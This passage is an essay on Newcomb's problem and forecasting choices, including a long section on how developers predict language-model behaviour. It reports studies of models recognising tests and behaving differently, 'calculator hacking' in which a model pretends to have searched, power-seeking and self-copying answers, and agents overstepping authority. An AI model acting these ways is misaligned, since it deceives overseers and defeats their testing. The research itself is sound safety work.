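Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem has to announce its forecast before the target chooses, fills the opaque box to match, and must never be wrong. What it can say depends on how the target responds to each announcement:

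| Target's habit | Told "one box", it takes | Told "both boxes", it takes | Announcements that come true | Target receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does as forecast | One | Both | Either | $1,000,000 or $1,000 |
| Always takes one | One | One | "One box" | $1,000,000 |
| Always takes both | Both | Both | "Both boxes" | $1,000 |
| Does the opposite | Both | One | Neither | No game possible |

The predictor can steer the target only if the target does what the predictor announces. In that case, a predictor that wanted to keep its million would announce two-boxing every time and always be right. It would need to know only how the target responds to each of the two possible announcements.

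Demski and Garrabrant add that the target can choose its pattern of responses to its own advantage. Here the best pattern is to take one box whatever the announcement, because a predictor that has to be right then can't announce two-boxing. But this means the target leaves $1,000 behind even though it already knows that the million is in the box. If the predictor can make mistakes, the target may also end up with nothing.

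Forecasts of probabilities can be self-fulfilling in the same way. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026) gives the example of a founder who asks an oracle, a system that only answers questions, how likely her startup is to succeed. Investors will also read the answer, and a confident one brings in money and effort. If the oracle says 0.1, the probability becomes 0.1, and if it says 0.9, the probability becomes 0.9. An answer of 0.8 is also self-fulfilling, though only precariously. Since all three answers would be accurate, the oracle's choice among them determines the startup's chance of success.

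Heitzig argues that asking how likely success would be if nobody read the answer doesn't help much, because the founder does read it, so the forecast describes a situation that doesn't occur. He proposes that the oracle instead report a range, determined by a rule set in advance. Under a mild assumption, the range runs from the probability of success with no answer to the value where repeated questioning would settle. If the startup had a 30% chance with no answer and repeated questioning settled at 10%, the oracle would report 10% to 30%. The report still influences the investors, but the oracle has no choice about how.

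When only one announcement can come true, the predictor can't steer the outcome and still be right, but it may have to announce something that wouldn't have happened without the announcement. Suppose a candidate would win 40% of the vote if nobody published a forecast, and that publishing a forecast P changes the result to 0.2 + 0.6P. A pollster who publishes 40% will be wrong, because the candidate will then get 44%. The only forecast that would come true is 50%. The economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, proved in 1954 that some accurate public forecast always exists if the public's reaction is continuous and stays within limits.

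Finding that forecast requires knowing how far people will believe it. Palacio-Vera (2023) considers this a stringent condition in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*. In his model, people revise their expectations after each error, and much depends on whether they copy others or do the opposite. Drivers who avoid a road because they expect a jam there tend to make the forecast wrong. Depositors who withdraw their money because they expect others to do so can make a forecast of a bank run come true, so forecasters who are believed can be right even if they could not have predicted the outcome privately.

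### Choosing whom to predict

A predictor can raise its accuracy by playing only with the targets it predicts well. Suppose it meets 100 targets and is 95% accurate about 30 of them but only 55% accurate about the other 70. If it plays with all of them, it expects to be right 28.5 + 38.5 = 67 times. If it offers the game only to the 30, it expects to be right 95% of the time, even though it is no better at predicting any particular target.

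With the usual stakes, 55% accuracy is enough to make one-boxing better on the evidential calculation. Selection matters when the visible prize is larger. A visible prize of $500,000, for example, raises the threshold to 75%. At 67% accuracy, one-boxing has an expected payoff of $670,000 and two-boxing $830,000, so a follower of evidential decision theory takes both boxes. At 95%, the payoffs are $950,000 and $550,000, so the same person takes one box. A target that knows how the predictor works can use the 95% figure, because being invited means that the predictor finds it easy to read.

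The predictor needs some sign of which forecasts to trust, such as the confidence score that let Ashok and May's probes abstain. It can also select occasions, waiting until the target faces a setting in which the predictor has seen it before. But it must not select on the choice it expects. If it invites only people it takes for one-boxers, it can be 95% accurate without any predictive skill:

| Who plays | Correct | Skill | One-boxing pays | Two-boxing pays |
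|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 100, half of each group one-boxers | 67% | 0.34 | $670,000 | $331,000 |
| The 30, half of them one-boxers, forecast equally well | 95% | 0.90 | $950,000 | $51,000 |
| 30 people of whom 95% one-box, with one-boxing forecast for all | 95% | 0 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |

The payoffs are based on the usual $1,000 in the transparent box. Some players have to take one box and others both, and the forecasts have to distinguish between the two groups.

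Selection can also make a public record misleading. In Arbital's version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor has been right in all 67 of its earlier games. The predictor above would have about a two-in-a-trillion chance of such a run if it played with everybody, but about a 3% chance if it played only with people like the 30. Anyone not selected the same way would be wrong to expect the same accuracy.

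A performer can also hide failures. Shalom, de Sousa Serro and colleagues (2013), in *Choosing in Freedom or Forced to Choose?*, tried two forces on 31 people in a shopping mall. A version of the card-flipping force worked on 14 of them. Another, in which the magician times the handling of the deck so that the intended card is at the spectator's fingers as they take one, worked on 17. When a force failed, the magician found the chosen card by sleight of hand. None of the spectators noticed, so to them the magician seemed right every time. Shalom and colleagues say that magicians normally improve their odds by picking susceptible spectators, which the study avoided by recruiting at random.

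### Foreseeing a choice and producing it

Selection leaves each target's choice as it was, so the predictor's 95% accuracy about the 30 is real foresight, though only about them. Forcing changes the choice. Olson could have written "Ten of Hearts" on a slip of paper and been right 98% of the time, but because of how he handled the deck, not because he foresaw what the spectator would choose. If he had flipped through the cards evenly, without forcing one, the same slip would have been right perhaps once in fifty attempts.

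A predictor can have high predictive skill because it foresees choices or because it produces them. Suppose a predictor knows nothing about individual targets but has two ways of describing Newcomb's problem. When the description emphasizes the million, 80% of people take one box. When it emphasizes that the boxes' contents are already fixed, only 30% do. The predictor tosses a coin. On heads it fills the box and uses the first description, and on tails it leaves the box empty and uses the second. It is right 80% of the time after heads and 70% after tails, or 75% overall. It forecasts one-boxing for 73% of the one-boxers and 22% of the two-boxers, a skill of about 0.5.

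The forecast matches the choice because it influences the choice. Someone else could expose this by picking the description at random after the predictor has made its forecast. The coin-tossing predictor would then be right half the time, while a predictor that had studied its targets would keep whatever accuracy it had for people who heard either description.

**A shortened deadline.** Magicians try to get fast, automatic answers and avoid giving spectators time to reflect, according to *On the cognitive bases of illusionism*. A deadline too short for the target to reconsider would help a predictor whose probe detects only the target's first inclination.

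If every target gets the same deadline, the predictor still has to tell one-boxers from two-boxers, and it does foresee what hurried targets will do. But its success is not evidence that it could foresee what they would do if they had an afternoon to think. If the predictor instead watches the target waver and ends the deliberation whenever the target leans towards the forecast option, it could get either result from the same person, so it is producing the choice. Newcomb's rules exclude this because the predictor must leave the boxes and the target alone after making its forecast.

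**Wording of the request.** Pailhès and Kuhn (2020), in *Subtly encouraging more deliberate decisions*, laid out four cards face down and asked people to select one. The third card from the left is the easiest to reach with the right hand. In their second experiment, 100 people held a glue stick in the left hand so that they had to use the right. When the experimenter asked them to "push a card", 60% pushed the third one. When she asked them to choose a card and then push it, 36% pushed the third one. Random picks would give 25%. People who took another card often said afterwards that they had first thought of the third one but changed their minds.

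A magician who always forecasts the third card is therefore right 60% of the time with one instruction and 36% with the other. If he gives everyone the same instruction regardless of his forecast, he is predicting how a crowd behaves. Magicians seem to be good at this. In a survey of 91 magicians, the average estimate was that 57% of spectators would take the third card, and 55% did in the first experiment. The people who took that card guessed that only 40% of others would do the same. But a magician who makes the same forecast for everyone can't tell which individuals will take the card.

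If he chooses the instruction to suit the forecast for each person, he is partly causing the choice, and some of his success comes from the wording. Other cues can be harder to spot than a change of instruction. *Influencing choices with conversational primes* (2020) reports that hints in a magician's speech and gestures influence which card people choose, and that people often don't know the real reason for their choice.

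The target's dilemma also changes. A target who knows how the coin-tossing predictor works and hears the description that emphasizes the million can infer that the opaque box is full, so even evidential decision theory recommends taking both boxes. Across the population, one-boxers still find the box full far more often than two-boxers, but only because they are more likely to have heard that description. If the predictor gave everyone the same description, hearing it would reveal nothing about the box.

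## How well developers can predict their own language models

In its own tests, a developer writes the prompts, so it controls what its language model sees. After release the users write them, and the developer has to forecast how the model will respond to prompts that do not exist yet. It has more to work with than a magician or a neuroscientist. The model usually has to answer at once, can't inspect its own weights and doesn't remember earlier tests, while the developer has all of the following:

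| The developer has | Forecast that this allows | What gets in the way |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | A single choice, by an exact rerun with the same inputs and seed | The developer needs the inputs before the model gets them |
| Unlimited copies | How often the model makes each choice on a given prompt | Rare choices show up only after a great many runs, which cost money |
| Restarts without memory | What the model does when it meets a situation for the first time, as often as the developer likes | The model may recognise a test by its form |
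| Chosen inputs | Which feature of a prompt changes the choice | Users write prompts that the developer has not thought of |
| Logs of earlier use | What users will probably ask the next model | Habits of use change, and no record proves what a model will do in a wholly new setting |
| Months of time | All of the above, before the model is in use | New tools and new uses appear after the tests end |

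Running copies of a model on chosen inputs can reveal what its choices depend on. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) investigates a mistake by Gemma-3-27B, a model that anyone can download. A user had asked it to explain a program containing a function that draws random numbers. Given the values 10 and 2, the function returns numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma misstated the range in 26 of 30 responses. With the function's two parameters renamed from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", only 1 of 30 responses contained the mistake. Other names that suggest a range, such as "upper" and "lower", brought it back. Anyone who knows this can predict Gemma's answer about a similar function without knowing how the model arrives at it.

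An AI agent ran the investigation, which took 5 to 15 experiments of this kind and cost about one or two dollars. At that price a developer can study thousands of behaviours, but can't run an experiment on each of the billions of prompts that widely used models answer every day.

### From a thousand prompts to ninety thousand

A model can pass a test of 1,000 prompts and still fail in use simply because it receives more prompts there. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to forecast such failures from the test alone. They estimated the probability that the model would respond badly to each prompt, whereas an ordinary test records only whether its one response was bad. That probability can be one in a thousand even if every response the tester saw was harmless.

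Small probabilities add up. If a model receives 100,000 prompts, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of a bad response, the chance of at least one bad response is 1 − (1 − 0.00001)^100,000, or about 63%. Usually, though, much of the risk comes from the few worst prompts, so Jones and colleagues forecast how bad the worst prompt will be as the number of prompts grows:

1. Estimate the probability p of a bad response for each test prompt.
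2. Turn each p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten prompts with the highest scores. Fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high.
4. Extend the line to rarer prompts than the test contained.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Suppose the worst prompt in a hundred has p = 10^−4 and the worst in a thousand has p = 10^−3. On a straight line, every tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies the exponent by the same factor, which here is 3/4:

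| Prompts | Exponent of p | Chance of a bad response to the worst prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −4 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | −3 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | −2.25 | 0.56% |
| 100,000 | −1.69 | 2.1% |

Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, tested the method on requests for instructions about 19 dangerous substances. Another model wrote 100,000 requests for each substance. From samples of 100 to 1,000 requests, the researchers forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others, for two Claude models and their base versions. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when the researchers used 900 requests to forecast 90,000. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, had larger errors and underestimated the highest probability 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the straight line.

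A second experiment comes closer to Newcomb's problem, because the model had to pick one of two options. Jones and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet many different instructions, such as to act as a sales or medical assistant, and asked it questions in which one answer would increase its power, keep it running or copy it elsewhere. They forecast the probability that the model would choose that answer under the instructions that made it most likely. The forecasts were off by 0.05 on average, but by 0.14 when none of the tested instructions had made the answer more likely than not, so the method is less accurate where developers need it most.

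The experiments also had the advantage that the test prompts and the later ones came from the same source, whereas real users may ask things that no tester thought of. For some behaviours, developers can estimate p only by collecting many responses to each prompt, and 100 responses to each of 10,000 prompts is a million responses. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a more efficient estimate and uses it for the same kind of forecast, predicting the risk in 70% of a set of 7,725 prompts from the other 30%. If a share F of prompts falls below some level of danger, the chance that at least one of n new prompts exceeds it is 1 − F^n. If F is 99.9%, the chance that at least one of 1,000 new prompts exceeds that level is about 63%.

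### Replaying real conversations

A developer that already has users can test a new model on what they asked the old one. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes how OpenAI does this. The researchers took conversations between users and one ChatGPT model, cut each one off after a user message, and had the next model write the reply. A third model checked the replies for misbehaviour, and the rate it found became the forecast for the new model. After the release, the researchers ran the same check on real conversations. The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

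For GPT-5.4, the developers finalized their forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour before they looked at the real rates, though they had revised their software after the model came out. They compared the forecasts with two simpler ones, one from a standard test of difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave, and one that assumed each kind of misbehaviour would be as common as in the previous model.

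The replays predicted the direction of change much better than the difficult prompts did. In the 13 cases where the rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replays were right about the direction in 12 and the difficult prompts in 7. Assuming no change was harder to beat, since that assumption is accurate when rates stay about the same. The replays came closer to the true rate than this assumption for only 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and on average they were no better. Among the 11 kinds whose rate changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, however, they came closer for 8.

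The researchers' worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while acting as if it had searched for something. OpenAI did not know about this before it appeared in GPT-5.1, and the researchers later found that replays would have revealed it before release. For GPT-5.4, they forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

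To find the cause, the researchers had GPT-5.4 replay conversations from its own period of use. The model and the kind of prompt then matched real use, so any remaining error had to come from the software around the model. That software accounted for most of the largest errors. Without its effect, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. The researchers suspect that the replays used a different system for generating replies from the one that serves the public, a mismatch they have since corrected. Even a developer with the exact weights and realistic prompts can be wrong by a large factor if another part of the copy differs from the public system.

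Such differences accumulate over long tasks. An agent that writes software may use its tools hundreds of times in one task, and each result affects its next step. If a replay has a 99% chance of matching the original at each step, it has only a 13% chance of matching through 200 steps. It may still reach the same result, but the developer cannot count on that. The developer also cannot safely run an unreleased agent on live systems to see what it does, since that could cause the harm the test is meant to prevent.

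Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model simulate the tools, and tested this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI's own employees had given to its coding agent. A judge model saw a real ending and a replayed ending of the same task and had to pick the real one. When the simulating model had no extra resources, the judge mistook the replay for the real ending only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to chance, when the simulating model could also consult the original run, the program's files as they stood at the time, a database of earlier tool results and read-only network services.

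Developers can't use replays to predict what the logs don't contain. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has less than a 10% chance of turning up in a replay of one million. Few other predictors have these logs, because, as OpenAI acknowledges, privacy usually prevents developers from showing them to outside researchers. OpenAI's forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44 when it used 100,000 public conversations from 2023 and 2024, compared with 1.75 when it used its own recent ones.

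All these forecasts are rates. A developer who knows that its model will misbehave in 35 of every 100,000 replies doesn't know which 35. To forecast one choice between two boxes, the developer would have to replay the exact conversation in which the model will face them, and the forecast would be as accurate as a run of a copy of the model with a new random seed.

### Asking the model about itself

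A developer could also ask the model what it would do. This would help most if models had privileged access, meaning knowledge of themselves that an outsider with the same evidence lacks. Researchers disagree about whether models have it.

In *Looking Inward* (2024), Binder, Chua and colleagues found evidence that a language model can predict its own behavior better than another model trained to predict it. They asked models to predict a property of a reply before giving it, such as its second letter or whether it would be an even number. They trained Llama 3.1 70B on thousands of such facts about itself, and trained GPT-4o, generally the stronger model, on the same number of facts about Llama. On new kinds of prompt, Llama predicted its own replies correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o managed 31.8%. With the roles reversed, GPT-4o predicted its own replies correctly 49.4% of the time,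 and Llama predicted them 36.6% of the time. GPT-4o's predictions of Llama stopped improving after about 10,000 examples, so a shortage of data does not explain the gap.

They also changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on another model's replies, without telling it about the change. Its predictions then matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time. They suggest that the model predicts a property of its reply by working out the reply internally, in effect simulating itself. This would explain why the models did no better than guessing the most common answer when the reply was long, such as when they had to name the main character of a story they would write. Llama was also no better than GPT-4o at predicting whether Llama would abandon an answer when a user expressed doubt. Llama was right 74.5% of the time and GPT-4o 76.5%.

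Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, question how to interpret such results. A model resembles itself more than any other model does, so it might predict itself well for the same reason it would predict a very similar model well. The researchers tested 21 open models, some of which differed only in the random seed used in training. For pairs of sentences, they recorded which one each model judged to be better English and which one it gave a higher probability. The more similar two models were, the better one's judgements matched the other's probabilities. After controlling for this similarity, the researchers found that models had no extra advantage in matching their own probabilities.

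The two results don't directly contradict each other, because Song and her co-authors did not train their models to predict themselves. Before such training, the models in *Looking Inward* also did about as badly as always guessing the most common answer.

*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) proposes a stricter definition of introspection, under which a model introspects only if it learns about its internal states more reliably than an outsider could with the same amount of computation or less. The researchers asked four models to write a sentence and then say whether their temperature, a setting that controls how random replies are, was high or low. Whatever the real setting, the models nearly always answered "high" after a request for a crazy sentence and "low" after a request for a factual one. They were no better at judging their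 own temperature than other models', and no better than chance.

Language models do seem to have some access to their internal states. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) added the activation pattern for a concept, such as text in capitals, to a Claude model's activations and asked whether the model noticed an injected thought. At the best strength and position, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 noticed and named the concept about 20% of the time. They did so before the pattern had affected anything they had written, so they can't have inferred it from their own text. But noticing an injected pattern is very different from predicting a choice, and Lindsey stresses that even the ability to notice is highly unreliable.

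### The disagreement in 2026

Three later studies compare models with outsiders on harder questions, and they do not agree either. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether a model's explanation of one answer helps others to predict its next. A model might judge whether a patient has heart disease and give its reasons. A second model, the predictor, then had to say how the first would judge another patient, who differed in at most two features. Mayne and colleagues measured the share of the predictor's errors that the explanation removed:

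(accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it)

An explanation that raises accuracy from 70% to 79%, for example, removes 0.09/0.30, or 30%, of the errors. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of questions, the explanations removed between 11% and 37% of the errors. They also helped more than explanations from other models that had given the same answer, even when those models were stronger. Mayne and colleagues conclude that part of a model's account of itself comes from privileged access.

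Some explanations make the forecast worse. In 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, the explanation led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, a car could go straight on and kill four men, or swerve and kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight on, explaining that it preferred not to take active measures when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved, contrary to its explanation.

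Karvonen and colleagues found that two language models had no special advantage in predicting their own behaviour. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to forecast whether a given change to a prompt, like the new parameter names in the Gemma example, would change their own behaviour. They then trained each model on the same kind of data about the other. Each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself. Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model, only read the transcript and did about as well as the models trained on themselves. Tools that describe a model's activations in words did not improve Opus's forecasts, but this isn't evidence against probes trained on the particular decision, which are a different kind of tool.

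*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) is the broadest comparison. It measured how 12 models behaved in nine evaluations, on behaviours such as bias, giving in to pressure from users, lying and breaking company policy. Each evaluation had many situations, and the task was to forecast how often the model would show the behaviour in each. Blandfort and Pawar scored the forecasts by their correlation with the measured rates, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relation.

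A model given only a description of the situation forecast its own rates with a correlation of 0.04, which rose to 0.24 when it was given the exact questions. It did slightly better, at 0.28, when the researchers asked what "capable AI agents in general" would do, and the average of other models' predictions about themselves did better still. The researchers conclude that the models have a theory of how AI assistants behave, but hardly any knowledge of themselves in particular. The one effect of the word "you" was that the models put their own rate of harmful behaviours about 15 percentage points below the rate they gave for AI agents in general.

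| What the forecaster had to predict | The model about itself | An outsider |
|---|---|---|
| A property of Llama's short reply (Binder and colleagues) | 48.5% correct | 31.8% correct (GPT-4o) |
| Whether Llama gives in to a user's doubt (Binder and colleagues) | 74.5% correct | 76.5% correct (GPT-4o) |
| Rates of behaviour, from the model's record (Blandfort and Pawar) | correlation 0.19 | correlation 0.28 (Claude Sonnet 4) |
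| Rates of behaviour, from the exact questions (Blandfort and Pawar) | correlation 0.24 | correlation 0.35 (average of other models' answers) |

The results fit together fairly well if a model's advantage in predicting itself comes from running a small simulation of itself. It can do this for a one-word reply, but not for a story or for its average behaviour across hundreds of situations. If so, the advantage matters little to a developer, who can run the full model for the entire reply. The study by Mayne and colleagues fits this account less easily, because its questions were less simple. But once the model has written down an explanation, the predictor can also use any private knowledge it contains.

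Blandfort and Pawar trained four models, each on records of its own behaviour. The models' forecasts improved for the kind of behaviour in the records, but the training also changed that behaviour, so they partly described how the models behaved before the training.

### Weaker forecasters and stronger models

In several of these experiments, some forecasters were weaker than their targets. In the study of explanations, the predictors were small or mid-sized models such as gpt-oss-20b and GPT-5 mini, and their targets included GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The predictors did better when they saw the targets' explanations, so a strong model's account of its reasons can help a weaker one predict it. But they also saw the target's answer to an almost identical question and had to choose between only two options, which made the task much easier.

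In the study of self-reports, Claude Sonnet 4 forecast each of 12 models from that model's record. The 12 included Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which are all newer and more capable than Claude Sonnet 4. Its forecasts reached an average correlation of 0.28, compared with 0.19 for the models forecasting themselves from the same records. These averages include weaker models, so they don't show how well Claude Sonnet 4 predicted the strongest ones.

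The method that did best used no intelligence. For each situation, Blandfort and Pawar forecast a model's rate by averaging the rates they had measured in the other models. These forecasts reached a correlation of 0.53, because models tend to find the same situations difficult or tempting. But the method makes the same forecast for nearly every target, so it works only where the targets are alike. In the evaluation of whether agents follow company policy, where models differed most, its correlation was −0.09, and no other method exceeded 0.24. The behaviour most particular to each model was also the hardest to forecast, for the model itself as much as for others.

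This matters for Newcomb's problem, in which the predictor has to tell one-boxers from two-boxers. Knowing what AI assistants usually do gives a developer a good base rate, but to learn what its own model will do, the developer has to measure that model's behavior.

### Tests that the model recognises

Developers measure a model's behaviour before release, mostly in tests, and the model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. This recognition is called evaluation awareness. Suppose a model misbehaves with probability p when it takes a situation to be real, and never when it takes it to be a test. If it recognises a share e of the tests, its misbehaviour rate in the tests is p × (1 − e). With p at 10%, a developer would measure 5% if the model recognised half the tests, and 0.1% if it recognised 99%.

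Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 by showing transcripts to a fresh copy of the model and asking whether each came from a test. They also searched the model's written reasoning for remarks that its conduct was being tested, and for "metagaming", which is reasoning about who is checking its work and how.

| Source of the transcripts | Copy classes it as a test | Reasoning mentions a test | Metagaming |
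|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.08% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |

Scheming here means secretly working against the people in charge, and reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the task as intended. The copy seems to have recognised tests mainly by obvious signs, such as exam-style questions.

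The columns give very different values for e. If the model recognises a test whenever a copy of it could do so on request, the scheming tests show almost nothing about real use, because the model would have mistaken only one of about 10,000 runs for real use. If it recognises a test only when its reasoning mentions one, e is 0.268, and a true rate of 10% would appear as 7.3%, an error that a developer could correct. The true value of e is probably between these, because a model may recognise a test without writing that down, and may also not consider whether it is being tested, even if it would answer correctly when asked. Williams and colleagues add that awareness in the scheming and reward-hacking tests was more often judged to have affected the model's decisions than awareness in replays.

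Replayed conversations nearly remove the difference, since the prompts come from real users. They give a developer a way to meet the condition in Kovařík's simulation games that the simulated agent can't tell the simulation from the real thing. So far the replays have mainly covered ordinary chat, leaving out conversations with attached files, business customers and other companies' software built on the model. A developer also can't replay a situation no user has been in yet. A choice between two boxes of money would look like a test to almost any model, and if a model takes one box whenever it suspects a test, its behavior outside tests would be hard to predict from tests alone.

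### Groups of agents and withheld models

The forecasts above concern one model working alone. Suppose a developer tests 1,000 copies of an agent at once and lets them exchange messages. Each copy has a 1 in 500 chance of proposing a forbidden shortcut, and the others tend to follow once one does. If the developer had first run a single agent 100 times, there is an 82% chance that no run would have produced the proposal. With 1,000 copies, there is an 86% chance that at least one makes it.

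A forecast based on one agent at a time would miss this behaviour, because each agent's messages change what the others do next. To simulate it, the developer would have to run the whole group. If the agents wanted the shortcut only to raise their score, the test provoked part of the behaviour, which is then weaker evidence than it seems of how the same agents would act in ordinary use.

A developer that acts on a forecast may also lose the chance to check it. Williams and colleagues could compare their forecasts with real use only because OpenAI had released the models. If a developer withholds a model from the public because it overstepped its authority in tests, nobody finds out whether it would have done so in use. Scriven's insurer likewise never learns how a driver he rejected would have fared as a client. A bad test result is still better evidence than a good one, because a model can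 produce a good result by recognising the test. If a model oversteps its authority even in a test, there is little reason to expect it to behave better elsewhere, unless the test provoked the behaviour.

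## Whether such a prediction gives the target a Newcomb problem

A developer can predict a target model's choice well without giving the target a Newcomb problem. Evidential and causal decision theory disagree only if the target's choice gives it new evidence about what is in the opaque box. If the target already knows everything the predictor knew, its choice gives it no further evidence, and both theories recommend taking both boxes. So for the theories to disagree, the predictor needs some information that bears on the choice and that the target lacks or can't use.

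### What the target must not know

Neal holds that in a genuine Newcomb problem, nothing the target knows while deliberating should change how likely it thinks the forecast is to match its choice, whichever choice it makes. This condition fails in a game-show story he takes from Viger, Hefer and Viger (2019). An oracle called Cassandra interviews the contestants and predicts their choices with 99% accuracy. One contestant says Cassandra asked her only whether she was a graduate student in philosophy, which she is. She knows that philosophy students overwhelmingly take both boxes, so she can work out before she chooses that her opaque box is empty. Cassandra's accuracy therefore gives her no reason to take only that box.

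A target can also infer the forecast from its own desires. In a better-known case like Nozick's would-be academic, smoking is harmless, but one gene causes both lung cancer and smoking. *Causation, decision theory, and Bell's theorem* (Cavalcanti 2009) puts numbers on this case. The gene occurs in 20% of smokers and 2% of non-smokers, and almost everyone who has it develops cancer. Fred values smoking at 1 and cancer at −100. If he treats his choice as evidence about whether he has the gene, smoking is worth 0.2 × (−99) + 0.8 × 1 = −19 and not smoking is worth −2, so evidential decision theory seems to recommend that he stop. Causal decision theory recommends smoking, since smoking can't give him the gene, and most people agree.

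The philosopher Terence Horgan's 1981 reply became known as the tickle defence. The gene presumably gives people a desire to smoke, the "tickle", and Fred can feel whether he has it. Once he notices the desire, he already has the evidence about his genes, and smoking adds none. Evidential decision theory then favours smoking as well.

The defence also works against the earlier probe that read inclinations with 90% accuracy but forecast only 74% of choices correctly, because targets reversed one inclination in five. Suppose that half of all targets lean each way. A target that notices its own inclination can do better than rely on the 74%:

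| What the target knows | One box is worth | Both boxes are worth |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about its inclination | $740,000 | $261,000 |
| It leans towards one box | $900,000 | $901,000 |
| It leans towards both boxes | $100,000 | $101,000 |

A target that leans towards taking one box thinks the box is 90% likely to be full whatever it does next, so even a follower of evidential decision theory should take the extra $1,000. The probe is as accurate as before, but the target's choice is no longer evidence about whether the box is full.

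The defence fails if the probe picks up something the target can't notice. That seems to be usual for language models, which in most of the comparisons forecast their own behaviour no better than outsiders did. The defence also fails if the forecast is about what the target will conclude from its reasoning. The philosopher Arif Ahmed, a defender of evidential decision theory, argues that a person can know all her desires and inclinations and still have to finish deliberating to find out what she will decide.

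Cavalcanti suggests that an AI program with access to the relevant parts of its own algorithm would never face a Newcomb problem, since it would know in advance what the predictor had forecast. But reading the code may not be enough, because the program would usually have to run itself to learn what it will choose, and by then it would have made the choice.

Cavalcanti also finds a case in quantum mechanics in which no amount of self-knowledge could help. Two people each measure one of a pair of entangled particles, choosing between two settings, and a formula combines many such results into a score. If hidden properties of the particles determined the results, independently of the chosen settings, the average score could not exceed 2. Quantum mechanics allows scores up to about 2.83. One explanation is that the hidden properties are correlated with people's choices of setting, much as the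 contents of the box are correlated with the choice in Newcomb's problem. Nobody could inspect these properties, because anyone who did could send signals faster than light.

An agent who accepts this explanation and follows causal decision theory should refuse to bet on a score above 2, no matter how often the bet wins. Cavalcanti counts this against causal decision theory. But few physicists believe the explanation, and an agent who thinks that one measurement influences the other can accept the bet on causal grounds.

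### How much more the predictor has to know

*Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox* (Hoang, 2020) makes the value of one-boxing depend on the predictor's additional data. The target, Alice, assigns a probability to her own one-boxing. The predictor, Omega, has all of Alice's data and more, and uses them to calculate its own probability that she will take one box. It then fills the opaque box with that probability, as Aaronson's predictor does. Hoang proves that the Bayesian calculation of Alice's best choice favours taking both boxes if she doesn't expect the extra data to reduce Omega's uncertainty enough, and favours taking only the opaque box if she expects them to make Omega nearly omniscient.

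Omega needs only a little extra data to give Alice a Newcomb problem. Suppose Alice thinks she is as likely to take one box as two, and expects Omega's data to move its estimate that she will take one box to either 60% or 40%, with equal probability. If she takes one box, the chance that Omega's estimate was 60% rises to 0.6, so the box is full with probability 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. If she takes both, the probability is 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48. The difference of 0.04 is worth $40,000, far more than the visible $1,000.

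| Omega's estimate, from a start of 50% | Value of the difference | Better on this calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at 50% | $0 | Both boxes |
| Moves to 49% or 51% | $400 | Both boxes |
| Moves to 40% or 60% | $40,000 | One box |
| Moves to 0% or 100% | $1,000,000 | One box |

In general, the difference equals the variance of Omega's estimate divided by a(1 − a), where a is Alice's own probability of one-boxing. If a is one half, Omega's estimate needs to move only about 1.6 percentage points either way.

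This calculation uses evidential decision theory, since it conditions on what Alice does. Omega reasons perfectly in the model, but which choice is better depends on its data, not its reasoning. Alice can also catch up with Omega by noticing her own inclinations. Each one she notices becomes part of her data, so whatever Omega inferred from it is no longer extra information.

### Neal's feasible predictor

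Ahmed calls Newcomb's problem a science-fictional situation that no real person will ever face. Neal replies by describing a predictor that needs only ordinary biographical facts, crude body and brain measurements, and some statistics.

In one of his examples, 80% of the population belongs to a group in which 5% of people take one box, and the other 20% belongs to a group in which 55% do. A predictor that forecasts each group's majority choice correctly predicts 73% of one-boxers and 89% of two-boxers. It can make both figures 77% by instead forecasting one-boxing for everybody in the small group and for a randomly chosen 13.9% of the large one.

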